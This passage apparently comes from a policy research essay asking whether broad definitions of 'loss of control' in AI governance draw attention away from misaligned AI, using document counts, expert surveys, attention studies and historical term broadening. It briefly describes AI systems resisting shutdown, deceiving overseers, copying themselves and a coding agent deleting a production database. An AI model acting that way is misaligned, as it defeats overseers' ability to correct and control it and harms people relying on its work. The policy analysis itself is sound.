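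The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, warns that the model tends to overstate coverage in documents that contain governance language. Such errors distort small counts far more than large ones. Suppose the model wrongly flags a given risk in 2% of the documents that don't mention it, and never misses a real mention. About 13 of the 38 documents flagged for misalignment would then be mistakes, compared with only about seven of the 332 flagged for system security.

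In April, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced that the same project had scored a wider set of just over 1,000 AGORA documents, including state, foreign and private ones. System security is again the most covered risk, followed by governance failure, lack of robustness, privacy and lack of transparency. The five least covered are AI welfare, interactions among many AI agents, devaluation of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm. Misalignment is in neither the top five nor the bottom five.

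This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the two analyses share an archive and a coder, and most documents in the wider set are American. The ranking has also changed since the pilot's first results, which covered about 950 documents and put governance failure ahead of system security. The collection had grown only slightly by April, and the team has been using spot checks to correct the coding tool, so the change may be due to the coding rather than the documents. A systematic validation study was still under way when the MIT AI Risk Initiative published the results.

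A different choice of documents might give different results. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on an effective altruism forum, scored 21 prominent texts from 0 to 3 on what they require, with at most 1 for aspirations in a preamble. The texts included the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and Anthropic's safety policy. According to the post, AI companies' own frameworks deal well with risks that overlap with the companies' commercial interests but leave out risks the companies help to cause, such as market concentration and job losses. Which risks a document covers may therefore depend on who wrote it.

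These are one person's judgements about a small, hand-picked set of texts. But the author chose the texts partly for their relevance to the most advanced AI, so they probably deal with control more than a typical section of a defence act does. Misalignment may be prominent in the few documents about frontier models and almost absent from the hundreds about everything else, and a count of all 684 would not show this.

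### How seriously experts take misalignment

A low count would matter less if experts thought the risk was small. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about the same 24 risks between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers.

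For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the figure fell to 9%.

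Misalignment was not among the five risks with the highest average severity, but the average also depends on how experts rate milder outcomes. False information made the top five even though its chance of catastrophe, 12.8%, was well below misalignment's.

The table sets these probabilities beside the counts from Hung and colleagues.

| Risk | Share of federal documents | Chance of catastrophe within five years, if nothing changes |
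|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 18.0% | 21.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.1% | 18.0% |
| Misalignment | 5.6% | about 17% |
| Competitive dynamics | 36.7% | 16.6% |
| False information | 13.3% | 12.8% |

Competitive dynamics (races that tempt developers to release unsafe systems) appear in more than six times as many documents as misalignment, although experts rate the two about equally likely to cause a catastrophe. Misalignment therefore gets less attention than might be expected from its rating, but power centralisation gets even less, and its rating is at least as high. Any explanation that applies only to misalignment, such as confusion over what "loss of control" means, would still have to account for the lack of attention to power centralisation.

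The experts' probabilities are uncertain. People rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and those who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried by it. The panel members were not proven forecasters, and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. The panel disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe and was especially divided on some risks, including misalignment, because there is no historical record to base an estimate on.

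The participants also had different outcomes in mind. One counted a coding agent that had deleted part of a production database as a real, if small, case of an AI goal conflicting with a human one. The same person's catastrophic example was an AI system that runs laboratory experiments and accidentally creates a virus that kills everyone. Another participant expected many narrow systems to cause modest economic and social damage, rather than one superintelligence to cause a disaster. A misaligned system that caused $100 billion of damage and was then switched off would count towards the 17%, so the figure is not an estimate of loss of control in the narrow sense.

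### Why these totals cannot show drift

Hung and colleagues give one total for six years, so their figures can't show whether attention to misalignment rose or fell. Yearly totals would show that, but not whether the meaning of "loss of control" had changed.

Because the categories are fixed, the counts can't show whether a phrase has changed meaning. Suppose that in 2021 an agency used "loss of control" for systems that resist shutdown, and that by 2025 it used the phrase for stolen customer records. A coder following the MIT definitions would correctly put the first passage under misalignment and the second under privacy. The data would show only a little less misalignment and a little more privacy, even though the phrase's meaning had changed completely. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), which ran another language model over 883 AGORA documents, has the same limitation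 because it classifies the content of policies, not the senses of words.

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counts how often OpenAI used certain words in 424 articles on its website between 2015 and July 2025. Mentions of "safe" and its variants rose from 24 in 2021 to 687 in 2024. Mentions of "alignment" rose from 4 in 2021 to 57 in 2022, then fell to 40 by 2024. "Ethics" never appeared more than seven times in a year.

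These are a company's texts, so they aren't evidence about governments, but they show how word counts can mislead. "Policy" peaked at 143 mentions in 2017, years before OpenAI was writing much about regulation, probably because in reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by reward, a "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. The article with the most mentions of "ethics" was an announcement that OpenAI had hired Uber's former chief ethics and compliance officer. A search for "loss of control" would return similar false matches from privacy law and aviation.

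The counts are also totals, not rates. If a company publishes three times as many articles, most words will become more common.

### A study that could measure drift

Much of the material for a better study is already available. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) offers the full text of every document in the archive for download. Researchers would need to add document series from outside the United States, such as the two editions of the *International AI Safety Report* and the three versions of China's AI Safety Governance Framework.

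Counts should follow the same issuers throughout, because a change in who is writing can look like a change in meaning. For example, a science ministry might use "loss of control" narrowly 90% of the time, and a consumer agency 10% of the time. If the ministry uses the phrase 90 times in 2023 and the agency uses it ten times, 82% of all uses are narrow. If each uses it 90 times in 2026, the narrow share falls to 50%, although neither has changed what it means by the phrase.

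The next step would be to collect every occurrence of the phrase and similar ones, such as "evade human oversight", in the original language, because official translations can be inconsistent. Researchers should also save dated copies of web pages. Wilfley and colleagues found that OpenAI had changed the label on a 2023 article from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety" after publishing it.

Coders would first remove passages that use "loss of control" in an older sense, such as an aircraft leaving its flight path. For each remaining passage, they would record what has escaped control, how severe the harm must be and whether people can regain control. They would also note whether the passage defines loss of control, gives an example of it or only lists it alongside other risks.

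Each question needs "not specified" as a possible answer. For example, the fifth principle in China's framework dropped its reference to human survival in 2026. This made the wording broader but doesn't show that the committee now had minor harms in mind, so the code for severity should change from "catastrophic" to "not specified".

Two people should code each passage independently, without knowing its date, because someone who expects the term to have broadened may read later passages more loosely. AGORA's quality check is a good model. Arnold and colleagues gave 21 documents to two pairs of annotators and compared the results across 77 tags. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the average was 0.83 and the lowest score for any tag was 0.43. A study of how the term's meaning shifts would need to publish such figures for each of its three questions,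 and judgements about severity would probably be the hardest to agree on. A language model could do the first search, as long as people checked a sample of the passages it rejected as well as those it found.

The main result would be the share of each issuer's uses that fit the narrow meaning in each year. The raw numbers should appear next to the shares. If an issuer had 15 narrow uses out of 20 in 2023 and 40 out of 100 in 2026, the narrow share would have fallen from 75% to 40%, which is evidence of a broader meaning. But the issuer would also be writing about the narrow danger far more often. A falling share could not show whether broad wording draws attention away from misaligned AI.

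The biggest practical difficulty is that there may be too few passages. The 38 federal documents that mention misalignment average about six a year, so a single document could move a yearly share by 16 percentage points. Researchers would probably have to combine years, for example by comparing the periods before and after the Bletchley summit, or rely on the few issuers that often write about loss of control. But longer periods make it harder to link a shift to a particular event, such as the Hugging Face breach, and issuers that often write about the subject may define it more carefully than the rest of government.

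## Whether a broad meaning draws attention away from misaligned AI

American federal documents mention system security almost nine times as often as misalignment, but that gap could exist even if every official defined "loss of control" narrowly. To show that a broad definition draws attention away from misaligned AI, someone would need evidence that it caused governments or companies to do less about the problem. This could happen in at least three ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

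- **Readers stop recognising the risk.** A minister who has met the phrase "loss of control" mostly in reports about deleted databases may picture a deleted database when an adviser means a system that resists shutdown. Officials would then rate "loss of control" as less serious than a plain description of the same event. Budgets might not change for years.
- **Money and staff go to easier problems.** Nobody has to be confused for this to happen. The head of a loss-of-control programme may understand the catastrophic risk perfectly well and still fund work on reliability, because it produces results within a year. Spending under the label would hold steady or grow while projects on deception and self-copying shrank, so only project-level records would reveal the change.
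- **A company meets its duty with ordinary security measures.** The loss-of-control section of its safety framework would describe passwords, access logs and defences against hackers, but no test of whether the model tries to evade oversight. A regulator would also have to accept this as enough.

### Experiments with headlines

The best-known experiments on distraction test the opposite claim, that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

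Some participants read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about its immediate dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that tone wouldn't distort the comparison. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

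The existential headlines worked as expected on existential risk. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on ratings of *immediate* harms were less tidy:

| Rating of immediate harms | Effect when first measured | Effect in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
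| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the 0.18-point *increase* in the table remained statistically significant. The one result that looks like distraction, a 0.42-point fall in perceived impact, narrowly missed the usual cut-off (adjusted p = 0.051), and the larger third study did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the third study is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its findings, but any distraction of this kind is probably small.

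We can conclude much less about broad definitions of loss of control. An experiment on these would need to show people milder failures and measure whether they then worried less about AI systems escaping human control. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about immediate dangers, but they report estimates only for the effects of the existential headlines. Their data are public, so someone could fairly easily check whether reading about immediate dangers reduced concern about existential ones. That wouldn't quite settle the matter, because it would show the effect of reading about a different risk, while the worry about broad definitions is that two risks share one name.

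The participants were also members of the public answering questions minutes after reading. They could rate every danger eight out of ten, whereas an official with a fixed budget who spends more on one danger has less to spend on the others. The experiments do give some reason to presume that people don't stop worrying about one AI risk merely because they have just read about another.

### Agenda-setting and scarce attention

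Research on agenda-setting, the process by which some issues gain public or official notice and others don't, gives more support to the idea that issues crowd each other out. Zhu's *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992) treated agenda-setting as a zero-sum game. An American evening newscast had room for about 12 to 15 stories. People surveyed named four or five important issues at most on average, even when they could name as many as they liked.

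In Zhu's model, coverage of an issue draws people's concern away from other issues, and coverage of other issues draws concern away from it. The change in public concern about the issue is the gain minus the loss. Zhu tested the model over 48 weeks in 1990 and 1991 on the federal budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession, the three issues Americans most often named as the country's main problem.

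Concern about the deficit and the war shifted as the theory predicts. News of a government shutdown in October 1990 shifted people's concern from the war to the deficit, and news of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the later military build-up shifted it back toward the war. But coverage of each issue also increased concern about the recession. Zhu attributes this to reporters often speculating about how the deficit and the war would affect the economy. The three issues accounted for only about 40% of poll answers, so concern could also have moved to or from issues outside the model.

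The recession is the more useful comparison for loss of control. A story about a coding agent that deletes a database could work like the war coverage if the reporter explains that the same flaw might one day let a more capable system resist shutdown. Without that explanation, the story is only about one software company's problem. The effect may therefore depend more on whether anyone explains the connection between the two events than on whether they share a label.

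Thirty years later, Peng and Zhu's *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (2022) examined Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020 on the most important problem facing the United States. It found that issues mostly competed, and that the balance between competition and cooperation hadn't changed over time. Issues tied to material concerns were more likely to compete, while those tied to "postmaterialistic" values more often rose together.

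These polls are about the public, but Jennings, Bevan and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of the Core Functions of Government*, studied governments directly, through the annual speeches in which leaders of six Western countries set out their priorities. They scored each speech by its entropy, which is higher when attention is spread more evenly across policy topics. The average score ranged from about 1.8 in France to 2.4 in the Netherlands. A speech that gave half its attention to international affairs would score about 0.5 lower than one that ignored them, other things being equal. Attention to defence, the economy and the running of government also narrowed the agenda. Space, science, technology and communications, which the researchers treated as one topic, had the strongest association with a broad agenda.

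The pattern is partly arithmetic, because attention almost automatically becomes more concentrated when a topic that already fills much of a speech gets more space, and more even when a rarely mentioned topic gets a paragraph. But it also suggests that leaders talk about technology when wars and recessions leave room for it. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026), which sorts speeches from 28 European parliaments into 21 policy topics, likewise describes some issues as always on the agenda and others as discussed only when there is space.

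If so, misaligned AI probably competes for attention mainly with issues outside AI policy. A war could push both runaway systems and biased hiring tools off a prime minister's agenda, however anyone defined loss of control. These studies can't show how attention is divided within AI policy, because a speech about AI escaping control could fall under the same topic as one about broadband.

### What the pandemic did to worry about climate change

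Psychologists used the pandemic to test the "finite pool of worry", the hypothesis that people who become more worried about one threat become less worried about others. Climate change was the obvious second threat to study. The results seem to conflict until one separates attention, worry and priority.

Americans' attention to climate change fell sharply early in the pandemic. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, examined all the links that Americans shared on Facebook from August 2019 to December 2020. On a typical day before late March 2020, 0.25% of the links mentioned climate change. Afterwards, 0.05% did, a fall of 80%. The number of climate links also fell, so the drop wasn't only due to pandemic posts increasing the total. Sharing of climate links briefly recovered that autumn, during record wildfires.

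Worry about climate change barely changed in Britain after COVID-19 arrived. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was didn't change significantly, and answers to the fourth fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. During lockdown, 55% thought climate change was a bigger future threat to the world than COVID-19, and 33% thought the reverse. But the study also found that the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half.

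Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, also found that as attention to COVID-19 rose in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that there is little evidence for a finite pool of worry.

There is evidence on the other side. Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* describes research by Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh, who found that people tweeted less about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher. They took this as support for a finite pool of worry, though a count of tweets measures attention rather than worry. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites findings that climate worry falls during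 armed conflicts, but calls the overall evidence mixed.

*COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern* (Beiser-McGrath, 2022) reports the strongest contrary result. It compares the answers that the same British voters gave in November 2019 and June 2020. On a scale from 0 (put economic growth first) to 10 (put the environment first), they moved about a quarter of a point towards growth. The share who named climate change or the environment as the most important issue fell by about one percentage point. Both questions made people choose between priorities, unlike Evensen's questions about seriousness. Attributing these changes to the pandemic assumes that nothing else changed people's minds in those seven months.

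Governments also have to choose, because they have limited time in Parliament and a limited number of people who can test an AI model. The findings on attention and priorities are therefore a better guide to them than the findings on worry. Officials could do less about misaligned AI while remaining just as worried about it. But even an event as large as a pandemic moved British voters by only a quarter of a point, and a looser definition in a policy document is a far smaller change.

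Another important limit of the comparison is that "climate" and "covid" are different words, so Evensen and colleagues could watch one decline as the other rose. If "loss of control" comes to cover both deleted databases and systems that resist shutdown, mentions of the phrase may well rise while attention to systems that resist shutdown falls.

### Money, staff and debates in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute works on both misaligned AI and ordinary security threats, so it is a useful place to check whether a broad meaning of "loss of control" diverts money or staff from misalignment. When advertising for researchers, it described its Control and Alignment teams as countering loss of control, and its Safeguards Analysis team as countering misuse. The institute therefore doesn't count work on hackers as work on loss of control, although the teams may still compete for recruits. It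 says it has hired more than 100 technical staff, but that total doesn't show how many work on each problem.

Funding for outside research on alignment grew after the institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. Its grant programme, the Alignment Project, began with £15 million in July 2025. By the New Delhi summit in February 2026 it had more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the broad meaning were crowding out work on alignment, at least for this one programme. However, some of the increase came from companies, so it doesn't show that ministers moved government money towards alignment. Spending on cyber defence may also have grown faster.

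Parliamentary records suggest that misaligned AI lost the government's attention only briefly, if at all. Ten days after the renaming, the technology secretary explained it in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. The letter repeated the announcement's examples, from weapons to fraud (Kyle, 2025). By October, a minister in the House of Lords had listed "risks from autonomous systems" alongside cyberattacks and criminal misuse, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

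A far more specific parliamentary question in March 2026 was about how the institute learns of incidents in critical infrastructure that might bear on AI's ability to evade human control and its tendency to take misaligned actions. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who answered, pointed to the institute's work with developers on measuring what their models can do. Two months later, in an exchange about hacking recorded by Westminster Brief, the questioner asked whether the government would change its cyber security bill in response to the weaknesses that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. The minister praised the institute for testing Mythos before its release and defended the bill's coverage of data centres.

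That exchange shows how an AI institute's work can become part of a debate about cybersecurity, but not that this debate replaced one about misalignment. It is reasonable to discuss hacking when a model is unusually good at it. Detecting a trend would require counting such passages from before and after February 2025.

The institute's standing in government has since risen. In July 2026 ministers announced that it would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. In the autumn Budget, the government promised more money for testing frontier AI, though the same fund also covers cyber defence.

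Britain is a weak test of the claim about definitions, though, because the institute's new name didn't change what officials meant by "loss of control". The record does show that a government can label AI a security issue and still increase its funding for alignment. The bodies that clearly adopted broader wording, such as China's standards committee in September 2026, did so too recently to have had much visible effect on budgets.

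### Reading companies' compliance documents

The EU's Code of Practice has defined "loss of control" broadly since July 2025, and California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, so companies' published frameworks are a better place to look for an effect. The xAI framework, which includes tests for dishonesty and sycophancy, comes closest to being an example, but those tests aren't ordinary security measures.

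It is hard to judge whether a company has substituted security for control, because the same precaution can serve both purposes. An isolated computing environment keeps thieves away from a model's weights and may also keep the model from copying itself elsewhere. A good test of each measure is whether it would still work if the model were trying to get around it. Encryption keeps a thief from reading a stolen disk, but it does little against a coding agent that holds the decryption key for its job.

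Several developers had safety frameworks before either set of rules applied, so a researcher could compare earlier and later versions from the same company. If the broad meaning had drawn attention away from misaligned AI, later versions would have longer sections on loss of control but fewer tests in which the model itself is the adversary. A company that never had such tests would be weaker evidence, since it may have neglected the problem under any definition. The Commission could not use its enforcement powers until August 2026, so regulators have had little time to show what they will accept.

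### Whether broad wording recruits allies

The rival explanation is that broad wording helps efforts to address misaligned AI. People who care about fraud, unreliable software or privacy may support stronger rules on loss of control if the phrase covers their concern, and the institutions they help to build can then work on misaligned systems too. According to David Krueger, people worried about extinction used this strategy when they widened the term "AI safety" to gain legitimacy.

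*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that people should assume claims of distraction are false unless shown otherwise, and cites Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that concern about extinction probably hasn't taken resources from work on present harms. Both defend concern about extinction against its critics. But if they are right that worries about AI don't compete, the same reasoning makes it harder for defenders of the narrow meaning to claim that talk of minor failures draws attention away from catastrophe.

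There is some evidence for the recruiting effect. In Hoes and Gilardi's first study, existential headlines also slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, so alarm can spread from one AI risk to another. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. But recruiting allies helps with misaligned AI only if some of their support goes to that problem, and someone who joins a campaign because of job losses may want retraining schemes and have no interest in whether models resist shutdown.

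Crowding out and recruitment could both lower misaligned AI's *share* of the work. They can be told apart by whether the *amount* of work on it rises or falls after a body adopts broad wording, compared with a similar body that keeps narrow wording.

Suppose two agencies each have 20 people testing whether models deceive their overseers or resist shutdown. One adopts a broad definition of "loss of control" and the other keeps a narrow one. Three years later, the agency with the narrow definition has 25 people on those tests. If the other agency has 12, the broad definition has probably drawn staff away from this work. If it has 40, the definition has probably brought in more support for work on misaligned AI, even if those 40 are a small minority of a much larger staff. If it also has 25, the definition made no visible difference.

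The comparison agency is essential because the same event can change both an agency's wording and its work. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* makes a similar point about AI investment, which critics blame on talk of extinction. It suggests that ChatGPT may have led first to the investment and then to the worry about extinction. The breach of Hugging Face could likewise have led officials to use "loss of control" more loosely and to spend more on preventing it, without either change causing the other.

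An experiment would avoid that problem. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* surveyed officials in 2022 and 2023, and a similar survey could include the experiment. All the officials would read the same descriptions of AI incidents, but half would get a broad definition of loss of control and half a narrow one. Each official would then propose a total budget and divide it among specific projects, such as shutdown tests and software reliability. Officials would need to choose the total themselves because, with a fixed sum, money for any new project has to come from another, and the experiment would find crowding out whether or not it happens in real governments.

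## What happened when security terms broadened

Governments have broadened other security terms, some of them long enough ago for the consequences to show. The closest comparisons to "loss of control" are probably "weapons of mass destruction", "human security" and "national security". These cases show the kinds of problems a broad term can cause, which are mostly different from those that defenders of a narrow "loss of control" predict. They can't show how often such problems occur, since these terms are well known partly because they broadened.

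### Weapons of mass destruction

In 1948 a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapons with comparable destructive effect. *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem* (Franklin, 2019) quotes a similar American definition, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "capable of a high order of destruction or causing mass casualties".

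Other American definitions of "weapons of mass destruction" are much looser. According to War on the Rocks, an online publication on defence, a study by Seth Carus found that the US government had adopted 20 definitions. The Departments of Defense and State concentrate on nuclear weapons and a fixed list of chemical and biological agents, while the FBI also counts high explosives used to harm people. The differences are understandable, since the agencies do different jobs, but they make communication incoherent. If the FBI announced that it had stopped ten plots involving weapons of mass destruction, a listener couldn't tell whether any of them involved more than a pipe bomb.

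Federal criminal law uses "weapon of mass destruction" as broadly as the FBI does. *Use of weapons of mass destruction* (U.S. Code, 2020), which Congress first passed in 1994, defines the term to include "any destructive device", including ordinary bombs and grenades. It sets no minimum number of deaths. Congress excluded chemical weapons from this offence in 1998 and put them back in 2004, so for six years prosecutors could use the section against someone with a grenade but not against someone with nerve gas. This probably did little harm, because another part of the criminal code dealt with chemical weapons.

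The best-known use of the law followed the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, which killed three people and injured more than 200. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Suspect in Boston Marathon Attack Charged* (2013) announced that Dzhokhar Tsarnaev had been charged with using a weapon of mass destruction, "namely, an improvised explosive device". Prosecutors also had plainer names for what he had done. *Federal Grand Jury Returns 30-Count Indictment* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2013) lists bombing of a place of public use and malicious destruction of property among the other charges.

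The term now covers much less destructive weapons than it did under the 1948 definition, which is vertical creep. The meaning of "bullying" broadened gradually, but Congress seems to have broadened this legal term in a single act of drafting, since none of the later amendments changed the clause on destructive devices. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would broaden "loss of control" in the same way.

The term broadened in another direction on 15 December 2025, when President Trump signed *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (Federal Register, 2025). The order extended a term for weapons to an illegal drug, which is horizontal creep. It calls illicit fentanyl, an opioid that has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic". It mentions possible large-scale terrorist attacks with the drug, which would fit the term's old meaning. But it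 designates all illicit fentanyl and its core precursor chemicals, in any quantity, so it covers even a single counterfeit pill containing fentanyl. It doesn't cover fentanyl that hospitals use lawfully, although the molecule is the same.

An executive order can't rewrite a criminal statute, and the statute's clause on chemicals requires a weapon "designed or intended to cause death or serious bodily injury". Most dealers would prefer their customers to survive. The order's clearest effects are therefore on what agencies do:

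- The Secretary of War and the Attorney General must decide whether the threat warrants lending military resources to the Justice Department.
- The armed forces must add fentanyl to their directives on chemical incidents inside the country.
- The Department of Homeland Security must use intelligence on weapons of mass destruction and their spread to identify smuggling networks.

Law enforcement agencies stand to gain most from this broadening. In the DEA's *Fentanyl Designated a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), the agency's head called fentanyl "a mass-casualty threat, not a routine narcotics case" and welcomed what the order "enables across the federal government". Critics worried about what it enables, and Human Rights Watch's *Trump Labels Fentanyl 'Weapon of Mass Destruction'* (2025) warns of militarised law enforcement and abusive military action. Beck's *Executive Order Designates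 Fentanyl as Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025) points out that the administration was already using military force against boats it accused of carrying drugs.

Stix and colleagues fear that people will stop taking a grave term seriously if it is applied to minor events. But when American officials broadened the use of "weapons of mass destruction", they kept the grave consequences and applied them to more cases. Tsarnaev faced death or life imprisonment under a law whose name suggests a far more destructive weapon than the one he used, and drug investigators gained access to intelligence meant for tracking weapons of mass destruction.

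### The effect on nuclear policy

There is little sign that loose use of "weapon of mass destruction" weakened controls on nuclear weapons, probably because those controls don't depend on the phrase. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 names nuclear weapons specifically, and international inspectors check nuclear material regardless of whether the FBI calls a pipe bomb a weapon of mass destruction. Russia did suspend its participation in New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, in 2023, but the war in Ukraine explains that far better than the phrase's broad definition in American criminal law.

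The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" may have done more damage to planning for chemical and biological weapons. Reichart argued in *Adversary Use of NBC Weapons* (2001) that it reinforced a belief that enemies would save these weapons for a last resort, most likely to keep a regime in power. An army that believes this may be badly prepared for an enemy who uses gas on the first day of a war. The 1948 definition already included chemical and biological weapons, so this problem comes from grouping unlike things under one name, whether or not the term later broadens. Similarly, someone who groups unreliable coding agents with an AI takeover might assume that both are unlikely and let an agent work unsupervised on a production database.

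The fentanyl order could still crowd out work on the original concern. It provides no money of its own, since agencies must carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations". Analysts who track nuclear smuggling might, for example, have to spend half their week on drug routes. But the order is less than a year old, and Homeland Security might equally well hire more analysts, or share intelligence it already has at almost no cost.

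### Human security

Security traditionally meant protecting states from attack. The United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 1994* proposed protecting individuals instead, from dangers that included hunger, disease, unemployment and crime. Newman's *Human Security* (2016) quotes the report's claim that most people's insecurity comes more from everyday worries than from "the dread of a cataclysmic world event". People who want AI policy to focus on present harms make much the same argument.

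UNDP openly wanted to move attention away from the older danger. Its chapter *New dimensions of human security* (United Nations) called for a transition "from nuclear security to human security". UNDP also hoped to pay for a global human security fund with the money countries saved on arms after the Cold War.

Broadening "security" to include "human security" didn't work very well. Governments adopted the new phrase without giving up much of the older, military kind of security. Japan sponsored a UN Trust Fund for Human Security in 1999, and by the start of 2014 the fund had paid out just over $415 million, according to Newman. That is less than $30 million a year, during a period in which the world's annual military spending passed a trillion dollars.

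In *Human Security*, Paris (2001) called the term "so vague that it verges on meaninglessness" and argued that it gave little practical help to researchers or to policymakers who must choose between competing goals. He suggested keeping it only as a label for a broad category of research. The Human Security Report, a publication on trends in political violence, chose a narrow version limited to violent threats. The report argued that a concept covering both genocide and affronts to personal dignity might be useful for advocacy but had "limited utility for policy analysis". Another reason for the narrow version was that other annual reports already covered poverty and disease.

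Defenders of the broad concept of human security think its critics judge it by the wrong standard. In *Global Governance and Human Security*, Kaldor (2024) treats it as the foundation for a system of global governance to deal with war, climate change, pandemics, famine and extreme poverty. She notes that Japanese scholars speak of its "conceptual resilience". Krause, a political scientist in Geneva, thinks the concept matters partly because policymakers took it up, unlike most academic attempts to redefine security. Newman finds its overall influence hard to judge, but he associates it with a wider movement that produced the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. That treaty covers one specific weapon, so it is a narrow result even if the broad concept contributed to it.

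To get a grant from the Trust Fund, a UN agency had to describe its project in terms of human security, a vague label, and explain what the concept added. The funded projects included mosquito nets, school meals, livestock development and help for former poppy farmers. Newman is sure that many of them improved people's lives, but he doubts that they gained much from the label, because development agencies do the same work without it.

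Meanwhile, governments removed the most awkward part of human security, the idea that a state can threaten its own people. In 1994 UNDP had listed torture by the state first among threats to personal security. United Nations officials later asked every member state for its views on the notion, including a possible definition. In September 2012 the General Assembly instead adopted a "common understanding" by consensus, as UN News (2012) reported. Under the UN General Assembly's *Follow-up to paragraph 143 on human security* (2012), human security doesn't involve force, replace state security or create new legal obligations for states. Governments keep the main responsibility for their citizens' survival and dignity, and Trust Fund projects need the host state's consent.

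A government that tortures its prisoners could therefore host a malaria project and take credit for promoting human security. Newman thinks this version arguably betrayed the concept's radical origins. The resolution's supporters could reply that many states would have rejected anything resembling a licence to intervene, and that unanimity required a weaker text. Both views are probably right. The concept was still very broad in 2012, but it no longer contained anything that would trouble an abusive government.

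### National security

People have complained that "national security" is too vague since the early Cold War. Wolfers (1952), in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, warned that the phrase could let people give an attractive name to whatever policy they favoured. David Baldwin, another political scientist, later cited him and argued that without clear concepts, scholars talk past each other and policymakers struggle to tell alternative policies apart.

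As the Cold War ended, the dispute turned to whether "national security" should cover the environment. In 1990 Daniel Deudney argued that it shouldn't, because national security institutions prepare for enemies who mean to do harm, whereas pollution is usually a by-product of ordinary life, often in the same country. He also thought nationalism was a poor motive for solving problems that cross borders, and doubted that environmental decline would often cause wars. A year later Stephen Walt defended a similar boundary for academic research. He defined security studies as the study of the threat, use and control of military force, and feared that adding subjects such as disease or recessions would make the field incoherent and those problems harder to solve.

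Deudney's argument applies to some AI risks better than others. Intelligence agencies are badly suited to preventing passive loss of control because it involves no enemy. An AI system that deceives its overseers is more like the opponents these agencies know. The agencies' habits of suspicion might be useful there, though their secrecy could keep outside researchers from checking their work.

The term "national security" came to cover more issues. In 2018 the United States used a national security law to put tariffs on steel from Canada, a military ally. The tariffs helped American steelmakers. In 2024 the political scientist Daniel Drezner published an essay called "How Everything Became National Security", in which he complained that issues join the list of priorities more easily than they leave it.

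It is hard to show that broader definitions of security weakened military defence. The United States still spends far more on its armed forces than any other country. The broader definitions may instead have left senior officials less time for military matters, which budgets don't measure. A national security adviser who spends the morning on steel has less time for a missile test, but so does one who spends it on a hurricane, and nobody would attribute that lost time to how security is defined.

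### Securitisation

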